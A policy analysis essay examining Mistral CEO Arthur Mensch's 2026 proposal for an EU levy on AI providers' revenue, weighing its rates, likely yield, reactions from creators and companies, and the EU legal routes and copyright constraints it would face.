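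*Can Europe have its AI moment?* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2026) reports that Mensch was in Brussels on 7 April 2026 to present Mistral's policy paper, *European AI: a playbook to own it*. The levy is part of measure 20 of 22. In the paper, Mistral repeats the terms from Mensch's Financial Times op-ed almost word for word, but places the levy under the competitive training of frontier models and complains that European copyright is "restrictive". The op-ed had opened by describing Europe as "a land of creators" whose legal protections were "patchy".

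### Who would pay

Mensch's proposed levy would apply to any commercial provider that places an AI model on the European market or puts one into service there. His wording is close to that of the AI Act. Because the levy would depend on where a company sells, one based in California or Hangzhou would pay if it sold in Europe, as would Mistral.

Mensch wrote that the levy would apply "equally" to providers based abroad. The summary at the top of ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* instead describes it as a charge on foreign AI firms to pay for European content, although the article itself correctly describes a charge on all commercial providers. The mistake is understandable, since Mensch stressed that foreign companies would have to contribute and most of the money would come from them. The summary also says the European Commission is "tending to agree", but the vote it relies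 on took place in the European Parliament.

Mistral's paper does not tie the levy to who controls a company, though it favours European companies elsewhere. It asks governments to prefer European suppliers when they buy technology in strategic sectors, and it sets out a detailed test of company control that covers voting rights, vetoes and the power to appoint directors.

Companies would pay a share of their revenue, "reflecting their use of content publicly available online", but revenue would reflect that use only loosely. A company that trained on the whole open web would pay the same levy as one that trained only on licensed books and public domain works, if both earned the same amount in Europe. Private copying levies are also approximate, but France bases its rates on surveys of copying. Mensch proposed no such measurement. Leaving it out would make his levy cheaper to run but harder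 to defend as payment for anything in particular.

### Where the money would go

The levy's proceeds would go into "a central European fund", which would invest in new content and support the cultural sectors. This is much more like the French cinema fund than a royalty. A novelist whose books were in every training dataset would not be entitled to money on that basis, though she could presumably apply for funding to write a new book.

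The proposal does not tie payments to the use of any particular author's work, and ITPro rightly pointed out that individual creators would not be paid for theirs. Authors as a group might be better off, but ITdaily's *Mistral advocates for ‘content tax’ on AI companies* goes too far in describing the levy as a way to compensate authors for the use of their work.

It's also unclear what "investing" means. The fund could give grants, or it could put money into films and games in return for a share of the profits, which would do little for poets.

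### What providers would get

In return, the levy would protect providers from liability for training on "materials accessible on the web". Mensch wrote that developers "urgently need" this legal certainty, according to Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe*, which quotes much of the op-ed.

Mensch's wording is broader than the existing exception in Article 4, because it doesn't require lawful access or respect opt-outs. Read literally, the protection he proposed would cover pirated novels in shadow libraries and newspaper articles whose publishers have opted out, since both are accessible on the web. He may not have meant to protect companies that download from pirate sites, and a legislature would probably exclude them.

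The shield would not cover everything a provider does. GEMA's cases in Munich were partly about songs that a system reproduced in its answers, and a company that had paid the levy could presumably still lose such a case. It is less clear whether the shield would cover the copy inside the model. The Munich judges treated storing a song in the parameters as an infringement in its own right, but a provider would argue that the storage is just a result of training and is therefore covered.

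Mensch also promised that the levy would not replace licences or the freedom to contract. He wanted licensing to grow "for usage beyond training" and wrote that the fund would "complement, not crowd out" direct deals between creators and AI companies.

This is true of some licences. A chatbot that answers questions about this morning's news needs a supply of new articles, which publishers could still sell. Mistral's agreement with AFP is of this type. A company might also pay to train on an archive that isn't on the web. But if the law already protects a provider that trains on a public web page, the provider has little reason to buy a training licence for it. Publishers would still be free to offer these licences, but would lose most of their customers for them.

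### The rate

Neither the op-ed nor the April paper contains a percentage, and journalists reported three different ranges. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of external affairs, told AFP that the company was suggesting 1 to 1.5% of revenue. Torregano gave 3 to 5%. Tech.eu mentioned a report of 1 to 5%, which it said Mistral had not confirmed.

Herblin-Stoop's figure is the best sourced, because she is an executive who speaks for the company and she gave it to a news agency on the record. The 1 to 5% range may just combine the other two figures. The source of the higher figures is unclear, but it matters because a 5% levy would be five times as heavy as a 1% levy, and about as heavy as the French tax on streaming services.

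### What the levy might raise

Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion by July 2026. What they would owe depends on how much of that revenue comes from the EU. If the share were 15%, a figure used here only for illustration, their EU revenue would be about $15 billion a year.

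Mistral's latest reported revenue figure is from February 2026, when Mensch put the annualised rate at "north of $400 million". PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains that this was the previous month's sales multiplied by twelve. Sharecast News (2026) reported that the rate a year earlier had been $20 million. If 75% of Mistral's revenue comes from Europe, as Mensch testified in May, the levy would apply to about $300 million.

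| Rate | OpenAI and Anthropic together (on an assumed $15 billion) | Mistral (on about $300 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $150 million | $3 million |
| 1.5% | $225 million | $4.5 million |
| 3% | $450 million | $9 million |
| 5% | $750 million | $15 million |

The total would be higher than the table shows, because Google, Microsoft, Meta and others would also pay. All these revenues are also growing quickly. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral was aiming for a billion euros of revenue by the end of 2026. With the same European share of revenue, it would then owe 7.5 to 11.3 million euros a year at Herblin-Stoop's rates. For comparison, $150 million is less than a fifth of what France's cinema taxes raise in a year.

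At any rate, the two American companies would pay fifty times as much as Mistral. But Mistral would pay a larger share of its worldwide revenue, because it does most of its business in Europe. With a 1% levy, Mistral would pay 0.75% of its worldwide revenue, and the American companies would pay 0.15% of theirs.

Mistral would also get more in return. Mensch testified that it trains its new generation of models in France, where French copyright law governs the copies made in training. A company that trains in Virginia is harder to sue in Europe over its training, though GEMA managed it with Suno. So the American companies would provide nearly all the fund's money, and Mistral would get much of the benefit of the legal shield. This explains why a European company would volunteer to pay the levy, though it doesn't make the levy a bad idea.

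A company owes a charge on revenue whether or not it makes a profit. Mensch estimated that a provider running models at scale keeps about half of its revenue after paying for data centres and electricity, so 1.5% of revenue would be about 3% of that margin. The margin also has to pay for research. Mistral planned to spend a billion euros on research in 2026, as much as its revenue target. But a percentage charge burdens small companies less than most regulation does. A start-up with 200,000 euros of sales would owe 2,000 euros at 1%, much less than the cost of a copyright lawyer.

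### What the proposal leaves open

Mensch called the op-ed a starting point, according to ITPro, and invited creators, rights holders, policymakers and other developers to take part. Mistral's April paper gives the levy only a few sentences, with no rate, size threshold or method of calculation. It is more specific about other measures. Its proposed visa should take 15 working days and cost participating companies 1,000 euros, and it would require sustainability reports only from AI providers with more than 500 million euros in revenue.

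The biggest omission is a definition of revenue. Mensch presumably meant revenue earned in Europe, since he wrote that foreign companies would contribute "when they operate here", but neither text specifies this. It is also unclear whether "Europe" means the EU or includes countries such as Britain and Switzerland, which EU law could not reach directly.

Even with the territory settled, somebody would have to decide which sales count as AI sales. A chatbot subscription is an easy case, but Microsoft sells office software with a built-in AI assistant, and Google shows advertisements next to search results that a model has summarised. A tax office could count all of that revenue, count none of it, or estimate how much the AI added. Companies would have a strong incentive to call the assistant a free extra.

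Mistral's own accounts would raise the same difficulty. Its customers pay for storage, and for processor time used for work other than AI. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) announced plans to build up to a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, which is the scale of a large power station. Mensch told the inquiry that cloud computing and AI are "really the same thing", which would weaken any argument by Mistral that renting out computers is a different business from providing models.

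The levy could also charge the same revenue twice when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a legal software firm buys 100,000 euros' worth of tokens from Mistral and uses them in a product that it sells to lawyers for a million euros. At 1%, Mistral would owe 1,000 euros on its sale. If the software firm also counts as a provider putting a model into service, it would owe 10,000 euros on its own sales, which include the value of those tokens. Mensch and Mistral did not address this double charge, which value added tax avoids by giving credit for tax paid earlier in the chain.

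Linking legal protection to payment is difficult for free and open-weight models. A company that gives a model away earns nothing from the download, so a 1% levy would collect nothing on it. If the company still gets the protection, it can train on the whole web without contributing. If it doesn't, publishing a model for free becomes legally riskier than selling one, which would be a strange result for Mistral, since it became known for giving models away. Other companies can also earn money from an open model. A European hosting firm might sell access to one that a Chinese laboratory released, and either could count as the provider. Keller's plan for Open Future is clearer on this because it would charge only for commercial services.

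Mensch and Mistral also didn't say whether the shield would cover past training, which matters a good deal to Mistral. If it covered only models trained after the law took effect, the copying that Mediapart alleged would remain open to legal claims. If it also covered earlier models, it might wipe out claims that rights holders already have, including some before the courts. The Indian committee proposed retrospective royalties for past training.

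They also didn't say who would run the fund. France offers two models. A state agency manages the cinema money, and rights holders' own societies manage the private copying money. A central European fund would also have to divide its spending among countries and art forms. Well-organised groups, such as French film producers, could find it easier to apply than Latvian poets, for example. Without rules on how the money would be divided, a writer can't tell whether the levy would benefit her.

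Mensch criticised the opt-out without saying whether it would survive. His offer suggests that it would not, at least for training. If opt-outs still applied in full, the shield would mostly cover works that nobody had reserved, and on Szpunar's reading companies can already train on those for free. They would be paying a share of their revenue for protection when they trained on a reserved work by accident, such as a novel that someone had posted on a forum. Providers would get much more protection for their money if the levy replaced the opt-out, but then novelists would have no legal way to keep a book out of AI training once a copy was on the web.

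## How creators, companies and scholars answered

In June 2025, nine months before Mensch made his proposal, the main French bodies for authors, composers, publishers and film producers took a joint position, which CSPLA (2025) published with the other contributions to its study. They wanted AI companies to license works through freely negotiated contracts, with each rights holder's consent. That is nearly the opposite of a levy like Mensch's, which would cover training whether or not the author agrees.

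### The first reactions

Even so, the organisations reacted differently to the op-ed. Sacem, the French collecting society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, had signed the joint position. On the day the op-ed appeared, Torregano reported that Sacem gave the levy a cautious welcome, while producers called for voluntary licensing agreements. The difference makes sense given how they earn their money. Sacem already pays its members private copying money for uses that nobody can check one by one. A producer who owns a famous film or album can expect a better price by negotiating alone.

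Most other creators' bodies kept insisting on consent. In April 2026 a group of French creators backed the Darcos bill in *Appel à mobilisation face à l'IA générative* (2026), an appeal from Scam, a collecting society whose members include documentary makers and journalists. They argued that AI can be legally secure only if it respects intellectual property. Mensch had offered money in exchange for legal certainty, but the appeal implies that companies can already get that certainty by asking permission.

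In May, 81 cultural organisations denounced "widespread looting" and said that sacrificing intellectual property was not an act of sovereignty, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), an automated news summary. The remark about sovereignty was probably aimed at Mistral, which markets itself as Europe's independent alternative to American AI companies.

International bodies take the same position. FICDC (2026), a federation of coalitions for cultural diversity, joined other organisations in asking for authorisation, remuneration and transparency together. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, 38 international organisations from the creative sector declared that there would be "no ethical AI without the authorisation of rightsholders" (International Publishers Association). Mensch's proposed levy would pay the sector, but it would not require rightsholders' authorisation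 and the proposal contains little on transparency.

The large American companies would pay most of the levy and had little reason to want it. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google both urged the US government to protect training on copyrighted material, and Google and Meta had funded research defending the European exception. A company that believes it is already allowed to train for free will see the levy as a charge for a right it already has. In France, AFNUM, a trade association for the digital industries, took a third position during the debate over the Darcos bill. Le Fil IA gives AFNUM's slogan as "negotiate rather than litigate", while Mensch was still arguing for a charge.

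Commentators were more divided. Carina Branco, a partner at a Portuguese law firm, called the levy legally credible and politically viable. Her *Of Works and Prompts. The Challenges of Coexistence* (2026) points out that HP, Canon and Apple have operated under private copying levies in many countries without apparent disruption. An unsigned analysis in European Business Magazine, *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content*, was much harsher and compared the scheme to a "compulsory purchase order". The comparison is a good one, because an owner whose house the government buys to make way for a road can't choose to keep it. But she is paid for her own house, while Mensch's proposal includes no promise to pay an author for her own book.

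These reactions do not settle whether the levy is a good idea. Mensch's case for it depends on four claims: that foreign rivals train under looser rules, that the opt-out has failed, that licences cannot cover most of the web, and that a fund would be fair to creators.

### Do foreign rivals have it easier?

Mistral's Audrey Herblin-Stoop told AFP that the dominant companies enjoy "extremely permissive regulatory contexts on copyright". The best evidence for this is two rulings by federal judges in California in June 2025, which *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) summarises. In *Bartz*, the judge found that training the Claude models on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that training them on books it had downloaded from pirate websites was not. In *Kadrey*, a different judge accepted Meta's training on books from pirate websites as fair use, but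 stressed that the plaintiffs might have won with better evidence.

Two judges in the same district disagreed about pirated books within days of each other, on very similar facts. Their rulings are permissive, but they don't provide the legal certainty that Mensch wants for Europe.

A third case went against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, which it hoped to compete with. A federal court in Delaware rejected its fair use defence in February 2025. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court also ruled that the training was not fair use, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). The appeals court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so its ruling does not decide the cases against chatbot companies. Rights holders will surely still cite it when a system's output competes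 with the works it was trained on.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors received final approval in July 2026. It covers roughly 480,000 books that the company had taken from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees. The court had sided with Anthropic on the training itself, but the company settled because American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, without proof of what the author lost, and one class action can cover hundreds of thousands of works. European damages usually follow the author's loss, the infringer's profit or the price of a licence, so a European author with the same complaint could have expected much less.

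American law is probably a little easier than European law on companies that copy ordinary web pages, and much riskier for those that keep pirated books. If Advocate General Szpunar is right about Article 4, copying ordinary pages is free in Europe too, unless the rights holder has opted out. The remaining difference is the opt-out and the cost of respecting it, a smaller gap than the op-ed suggests.

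Mensch's phrase "non-existent" presumably refers to China, but China has fairly strict rules on paper and enforces them weakly. Its rules on public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use lawfully sourced training data and respect intellectual property. Chinese copyright law has no text and data mining exception like Article 4. In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou held an AI service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and awarded 10,000 yuan, less than 1,500 euros. Branco writes that Chinese laboratories "do not worry about copyright", which is understandable when damages are that small.

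Even if Mensch is right that his rivals have an advantage, a levy on European sales would not remove it. The American company would still train its models under American law and Mistral under French law, and both would pay the same percentage on their European sales. The liability shield would close the gap, but a legislature could grant that without charging anyone. Looser rules abroad are an argument for giving European developers more freedom, but Mensch needs a different argument for the levy.

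He argues that European politicians would never grant the shield for nothing. That is probably true, but it concerns what parliaments will accept, and doesn't settle whether creators would get a good price.

### What failed opt-outs argue for

Almost everyone agrees that the opt-out works badly. The French Senate, in a note on the Darcos bill, says that the opt-out has a very limited effect because rights holders cannot see what companies have used, and that AI providers do not always respect it. Mensch complains that copies spread to sites the rights holder does not control.

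These faults call for different remedies. If companies ignore valid opt-outs and nobody can find out, the natural remedy is more disclosure and easier lawsuits, which is what the Sénat chose. Rights holders see the levy roughly as asking thieves to pay a small percentage of their income into a fund for their victims, and that objection is hard to answer where companies disregard opt-outs.

The spread of copies is a better argument for Mensch, because an honest company can still end up with a novel in its training data that someone pasted into a forum. But engineers already search training data for duplicate and near-duplicate passages, since repeated text makes models worse and encourages memorisation. They could use similar tools to compare the data with a register of reserved books. Publishers would deposit their texts, the register would turn them into digital fingerprints, and companies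 would remove matching passages.

Such a register would catch whole chapters much more reliably than short quotations, translations or plot summaries. It would suit publishers with staff and good records better than a poet with two short books, and it would do nothing about models already trained. But it would help with the copies that Mensch says make the opt-out unworkable, and neither the op-ed nor Mistral's April paper explains why a levy would be better.

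Opt-outs could cause problems even if they succeed. When the French Ministère de la Culture commissioned the CSPLA study, it warned that large-scale opt-outs could make AI systems less reliable and leave less French content in them. A French novelist may be happy with that, but teachers, librarians and ministers may not want students to use systems that cover American fiction much better than French fiction. An effective opt-out also brings authors no money, because a company that leaves a book out of its training data owes nothing for it.

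This is the strongest reason to prefer payment to refusal, and it differs from the one Mensch gave. The argument is that society benefits when models learn from everything, so authors should accept the use and be paid for it. Supporters of this argument would want a levy even if robots.txt worked perfectly, while opponents would want a better opt-out however badly the current one works. The current opt-out's failure makes reform urgent for both groups, but it isn't a reason to choose one reform over the other.

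### How far licences can reach

The usual argument against licensing is based on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding an owner, agreeing a price and writing a contract. For the open web, these costs are enormous compared with the value of the content. If a company trained on ten million websites and spent 20 euros on each to find the owner and agree terms, it would spend 200 million euros before paying any owner. Many owners would have only a few hundred pages worth a few cents each, and some would have died or would not know that they owned the content.

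Rights holders can counter by pointing to actual deals. In May 2024 OpenAI signed a five-year agreement with News Corp, which the Wall Street Journal, a News Corp newspaper, valued at more than $250 million. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book, half of the total fee, for a three-year training licence that they were free to decline. These deals show that AI companies will pay for particular content they want. But both sellers had large catalogues and lawyers, so the deals are little guide to whether AI companies would pay for forum threads or cookery blogs.

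Even sellers with clear rights may need government support. Press publishers have had their own right in EU law since 2019, but the French ones still struggled to get paid. Meta is now under an interim order in France to negotiate with them in good faith and hand over the necessary information within 15 days (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026), but publishers of novels have no such order.

Collecting societies are the obvious way to extend licences to smaller authors, but they are only starting to do this. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?*, reports that the body supervising French societies has recommended that seven of them, including Sacem, agree on common principles for their first AI licences. This is sensible, since a company facing seven sets of terms can negotiate first with the weakest society. It also means that the French societies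 still had to agree on the basics more than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

A collecting society can normally license only its members' works. Under extended collective licensing, some countries let a representative society also license the works of non-members who do not object. The Spanish culture ministry drafted a decree of this kind for AI in late 2024 and withdrew it within weeks, after creators protested, even though it would have let them opt out. Mensch's levy might not allow that, so authors are unlikely to welcome it.

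The developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, insisted on consent and used data from willing rights holders, including the big Dutch news publishers. According to *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, the publishers receive nothing up front and share half of the revenue from licensing the model. Because early tests suggest that the model can't compete, the post values their share at "50% of next to nothing". It also says that GPT-NL has more or less recreated a levy by contract, with a common pot and a formula for dividing it. A law could extend this arrangement, which covers only one small model, to the companies that earn money from AI.

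The post supports a levy on AI revenue but slightly overstates one example, since a modest public project would struggle to compete with OpenAI even if it could train on every book in the world. Its point about reach still holds, because consent-based deals collect money only from developers who agree to them, and the developers with the most revenue can decline.

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani argue that strong property rights would underpay creators even if contracts cost nothing to write. In their model, creator *i*'s work is a signal *sᵢ = X + εᵢ*, where *X* is the best answer to some question and *εᵢ* is an error. Creators can reduce the error by working harder, at a rising cost. A single AI company buys the signals and combines them into the most precise estimate of *X* it can.

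The trouble comes from overlap. If creators' errors are correlated, each new work partly repeats what the company has already bought. With *N* creators of equal precision *k* and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, the combined precision works out as

*K = Nk / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

For example, ten creators with *k* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.5 would together give the company a precision of about 1.82. If one of them refused to sell, the other nine would still give it 1.80, so the company has little reason to offer her more than the lost 0.02 is worth. If it treats all ten this way, and its profit rises in proportion to precision, it pays them about a tenth of the value they jointly created. If their work did not overlap, the same rule would pay them all of that value.

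This fits Farchy and Blain's doubts that news deals will spread. It also makes a clear right to refuse seem less likely to get individual authors a decent price, because a company loses very little from a refusal when thousands of similar works remain available.

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, the AI company also prefers representative material, so the market penalizes originality and rewards people for producing more of what already exists. The model suits recipe sites and news summaries better than novels, which aren't attempts to estimate a correct answer. It also has only one buyer, whereas competition between AI companies might push prices up.

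They propose an intermediary to coordinate the owners and divide royalties among them, though they describe this part of their work as preliminary. The proposal supports collective bargaining, but only partly supports Mensch's plan. A society that licenses all ten creators together can refuse on behalf of all ten, and the company then stands to lose everything. GEMA has this kind of power when its members' rights are enforceable. A central fund wouldn't need to bargain, but it wouldn't reward the creators whose work was most useful.

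Licences can cover large catalogues and, with effort, the members of collecting societies, but not most of the web. Mensch is right about that, but his shield would extend well beyond the works that licences can't cover. It would apply to News Corp's archive, if that were put online, as much as to a cookery blog. A levy meant to fill the gap could exclude works that a publisher or society actually offers to license, which would give producers less reason to oppose it.

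### Losing the right to refuse

Some authors do not want a machine to imitate them at any price, and a fund could not satisfy them. Syndicat national de l'édition's *Authors and Publishers Unite in Lawsuit against Meta to Protect Copyright* explains that the French publishers' association and two authors' associations are suing Meta in Paris for training on their members' books without consent. They want the unauthorised datasets completely withdrawn. The International Publishers Association quotes the president of the French writers' society, Christophe Hardy, who wants AI companies to offer fair remuneration "when necessary". A fund might satisfy him. The president of the composers' association worries about "fake books" that compete with real ones.

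Supporters of a levy answer that a creator's right to refuse is already worth very little because the opt-out works so badly. The Wolters Kluwer post describes the levy as a collective trade in which creators give up the power to refuse an individual developer and get a share of all developers' revenue.

That is a good deal for creators as a group if the share is large enough. But it is odd to tell a creator to sell a right because others have been violating it. The right is weak partly because companies have weakened it, and a court ruling or the Darcos bill could strengthen it. Rights holders who reject the levy are betting that this will happen. That bet looked better after GEMA's two wins in Munich than it did when Mensch made his offer, but Szpunar's reading of Article 4 has since made it look worse.

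Large rights holders also have more to lose from the levy than small ones. A record company can use a credible threat to sue as leverage in a negotiation worth millions. A poet without that leverage might be better off trading a right she can't use for a chance of a grant. This could explain why the loudest calls for voluntary licences came from producers.

The law could also let authors keep some power to refuse the use of their work. Open Future would combine its levy with an opt-out for individual creators, so a novelist could withdraw her books and companies would still pay the same percentage. Mensch's version gives authors less because its main appeal is the legal protection it offers AI companies, and each exception would weaken that appeal.

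### What creators would get

Branco expects that the fund's money won't necessarily reach the people whose works trained the models. She thinks independent creators would be left with "rhetoric but no financial reward". She compares this with Spotify, but the comparison isn't quite right. Spotify's payments depend on the number of streams, so a musician with few listeners can at least see why she earns almost nothing. If Mensch's fund turned down a novelist, she would get nothing, however much of her work the models had used.

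Licences do not automatically solve this problem. According to the Wolters Kluwer post, the Dutch authors' union says it is unclear whether and how journalists will be paid for their articles in the GPT-NL archives, since the publishers signed the deal. HarperCollins gave authors half of its fee. Legislators could write a similar split into a levy, as France does for private copying, which might serve individual authors better than a contract between two companies.

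The amount matters at least as much as the route. On the illustrative revenue figures used earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would pay $150 million a year at 1% and $225 million at 1.5%. Liora's *Mistral AI reveals proposed levy funding European cultural creators* gives a figure of hundreds of millions of euros a year without showing the calculation, but that range is plausible.

Eurostat counted about 7.8 million people in cultural employment in the EU in 2023. Divided equally among them, $150 million would come to $19 each, and $225 million to $29. Even at 5%, the highest rate journalists reported, the two companies would provide less than $100 per person.

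Nobody proposes to divide the money that way, and the 7.8 million include people who aren't artists, such as theatre accountants. With $150 million a year, a fund could make 7,500 grants of $20,000. That would be a large programme by the standards of literature, but it would reach fewer than one in a thousand of the people Eurostat counts. According to a question put to the government in the Assemblée nationale, the cultural industries' value added in France alone is more than 40 billion euros. At 1%, the two companies' payments for the whole EU would be about a third of one percent of that.

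The levy looks even smaller next to the settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over one set of books. At 1%, the two companies would take ten years to pay that much. The comparison is a little unfair to Mensch, because the settlement was a single payment for piracy, increased by the threat of American damages. The companies would pay the levy every year, and the amount would grow with their revenue. If their European revenue doubled annually, their total payments would pass $1.5 billion in the fourth year. The settlement also covered only books registered in time with the US Copyright Office, which left out many European authors.

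A licence price may be a better measure. HarperCollins's deal priced a three-year licence at $5,000 a book. At that price, $150 million would license 30,000 books to one company, while the shield would cover every company's use of the whole web.

The levy could still be worthwhile. If the Court of Justice agrees with Szpunar, creators are owed nothing for most training, so $150 million a year would be a gain. If the Court takes a narrower view of the exception, they may be selling valuable claims for very little. The case for Mensch's rate of 1 to 1.5% therefore depends on a legal question that was still open when Herblin-Stoop suggested that rate, and a legislature could reasonably wait for the answer before setting one.

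### Mistral's interest in the levy

Mistral has its own motives for proposing the levy, as some critics point out. European Business Magazine calls the company the chief beneficiary of its own proposal. Branco writes that the levy would help Mistral manage its copyright exposure after the investigations into its training data, and would raise costs for its larger rivals.

Mistral's legal exposure is the more serious point. At 1%, the company would pay about $3 million a year on the revenue it reported in February. A settlement the size of Anthropic's, $1.5 billion, would have cost it nearly four years of sales at that month's rate. As insurance, the levy would be fairly priced if Mistral had a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing that much. A European court would probably order much less. If the loss were $100 million, the levy would be fairly priced at a 3 in 100 chance each year. After Mediapart's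 investigation, Mistral's lawyers could easily put the risk higher.

The claim about rivals' costs is weaker. OpenAI would pay far more than Mistral, but both would pay the same share of their European sales, so the levy alone would not help Mistral undercut anyone. Any competitive advantage would come from the shield.

Mensch is poorly placed to object to this kind of criticism, because he makes it himself. In June 2026 he said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted AI regulation in order to stop competitors from catching up, as franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported. In September Mistral again accused others in the industry of using calls for regulation to strengthen their market position, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). If a company's interest were enough to discredit its proposals, it would discredit Mensch's levy as well as his competitors' calls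 for regulation.

Mensch has a selfish reason to want the levy, but the problem it is meant to solve may still be real. Most of the facts behind the levy do not depend on his word. The Sénat, which voted unanimously for the bill he opposes, agrees with him that opt-outs work badly. Senftleben and Open Future argued for levies before he did, and they don't sell AI models. The people on the other side have interests too. Big producers do better from private deals than small authors would, and a collecting society may like a levy more if the money passes through its accounts.

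Mistral's self-interest helps identify which details of the proposal to check. The low rate, the very broad legal shield and the lack of terms covering past training would each suit the company, but a legislature could change all three and still have a levy.

Chudeau and Calvez (2026), in *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances*, a French parliamentary report of 1 July 2026, went some way towards this by proposing a flat-rate contribution from AI providers to support culture, which would not rule out licence agreements. Well-behaved providers would pay less, and Arcom, the French media regulator, could supervise them. The report also backs a legal presumption that providers have used cultural works, which would make the providers easier to sue. Choppin (2026), in *IA / SACD*, reports that the SACD, a society of dramatists and screenwriters that had signed the 2025 joint position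 on consent, welcomed the report's proposals the next day. The SACD was responding to the whole package and may have liked the presumption more than the contribution. Mensch had asked creators to give up their claims in return for the money, but under this plan they would receive the money and keep their claims.

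## What kind of law the levy would need

Mensch called his charge a levy, which leaves its legal form open. It could be a tax, a remuneration right (a claim to payment for a use that the rights holder cannot forbid) or a condition of selling AI models in the EU. The choice affects whether a single government can block the law. It also affects whether all the money can go to new films and novels, as Mensch wants, or has to reach the people whose work the providers copied.

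### A tax

Under Article 113 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, all 27 governments must agree before the EU can harmonise turnover taxes or other indirect taxes, and the European Parliament only gives an opinion. Ireland, where OpenAI, Google and Meta have their European headquarters, could by itself block a tax on AI revenue. Every member state would also have to ratify any decision to use the money to finance the EU budget as one of its "own resources".

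The European Commission has already tried to tax digital revenue. In March 2018 it proposed a 3% tax on revenue from online advertising, platforms and the sale of user data. The tax would have applied to companies with more than 750 million euros of revenue worldwide and 50 million in the EU, and the Commission expected it to raise about 5 billion euros a year. France and Germany narrowed the plan to advertising, but Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland still objected, and finance ministers gave up in March 2019. The Commission then promised a new digital levy and shelved it in July 2021, during talks on a global tax agreement. In July 2025 it left the idea out of its plans for financing the next long-term budget.

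An AI levy might win more support than the 2018 tax because the money would go to culture, but every government would have to approve it, and Ireland would have much the same reasons to object. Nine or more countries can go ahead without the others under a procedure called enhanced cooperation. Eleven countries tried this in 2013 with a tax on financial transactions but never adopted it.

Governments can also tax alone. France has charged 3% on some digital revenue since 2019, and Italy, Austria, Spain and the UK followed, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. But no national parliament could provide Mensch's liability shield. France ran into this limit after it let a collecting society license digital editions of out-of-print twentieth-century books unless the author objected within six months. The Court of Justice of the European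 Union (2016) held that authors keep the exclusive right to authorise copying except where the EU's copyright directive expressly provides an exception. An author's silence could count as consent only if she had been told about the planned use, which the French law did not ensure. EU legislators later wrote an exception for such books.

So France could tax Mistral and OpenAI without asking anyone, but only the EU could protect them in return.

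### A remuneration right

Copyright laws need less agreement. The EU passes them as internal market legislation, mainly under Article 114 of the treaty. That takes a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, meaning at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Six governments, including Italy, Poland and the Netherlands, voted against the 2019 Copyright Directive, and it still passed.

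Under this route, no single country could veto the levy, but Parliament could. In March 2026 Parliament opposed letting AI providers obtain "a global licence" for training "in exchange for a flat-rate payment" (quoted in Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing*). Ministers could pass a tax despite that objection, but not a copyright law.

Legislators would also have to narrow the exclusive right to authorise copying, since the payment would replace the author's power to refuse. Article 4 of the 2019 directive already narrows that right for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. A new law could drop the opt-out and require payment instead.

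Mensch's phrase "materials accessible on the web" would also cover pirated books. The Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the private copying exception does not cover copies from unlawful sources. In *Hewlett-Packard v Reprobel* (2015), it also rejected a Belgian levy that partly covered such copies. An AI law built on the same principles could not protect a provider that had downloaded a shadow library, even if the provider paid the levy.

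### The three-step test

Although EU legislators can rewrite their own directives, they can't repeal the three-step test, which comes from Article 9 of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The EU is not a party to the convention, but the Court of Justice explained in *Luksan v van der Let* (2012) that the EU must comply with its main articles because it joined a later treaty that requires this. An exception must pass every step, so one that fails the first or second fails the test even if it provides for payment.

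The test first limits exceptions to certain special cases. In 2000, after a European complaint, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel applied this requirement to an American law that let many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. The panel wanted exceptions to be clearly defined and narrow, and it rejected this one partly because about 70% of bars and restaurants qualified. Legal protection for training on the whole web looks hard to justify by that standard. However, Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points out that private copying also affects huge numbers of works and survives the test, so much depends on how precisely the law defines its purpose and scope.

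Branco asks whether anyone can define "publicly available online" precisely enough to withstand a legal challenge. This problem seems fixable, since a law could cover only copies made to train a model, from pages without a paywall or other barrier, and exclude obviously illegal sites.

The exception must also not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, which means the ways its owner would ordinarily make money from it. The WTO panel included markets that were likely to become important in the future. According to the Wolters Kluwer post, a shield limited to training copies should pass more easily, because a single work in a vast dataset probably earns too little to matter to its owner. That is true of a cookery blog, but the $5,000 a book in HarperCollins's deal is significant income for the owner of an old novel that sells a few dozen copies a year.

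The same post cites a British Film Institute study that counted more than 79 licensing deals with AI developers between March 2023 and February 2025. Each new deal makes training licences look more like a normal way to earn money from a work, so the shield may become harder to defend the longer legislators wait. The shield would be safer if it excluded works that somebody offers to license.

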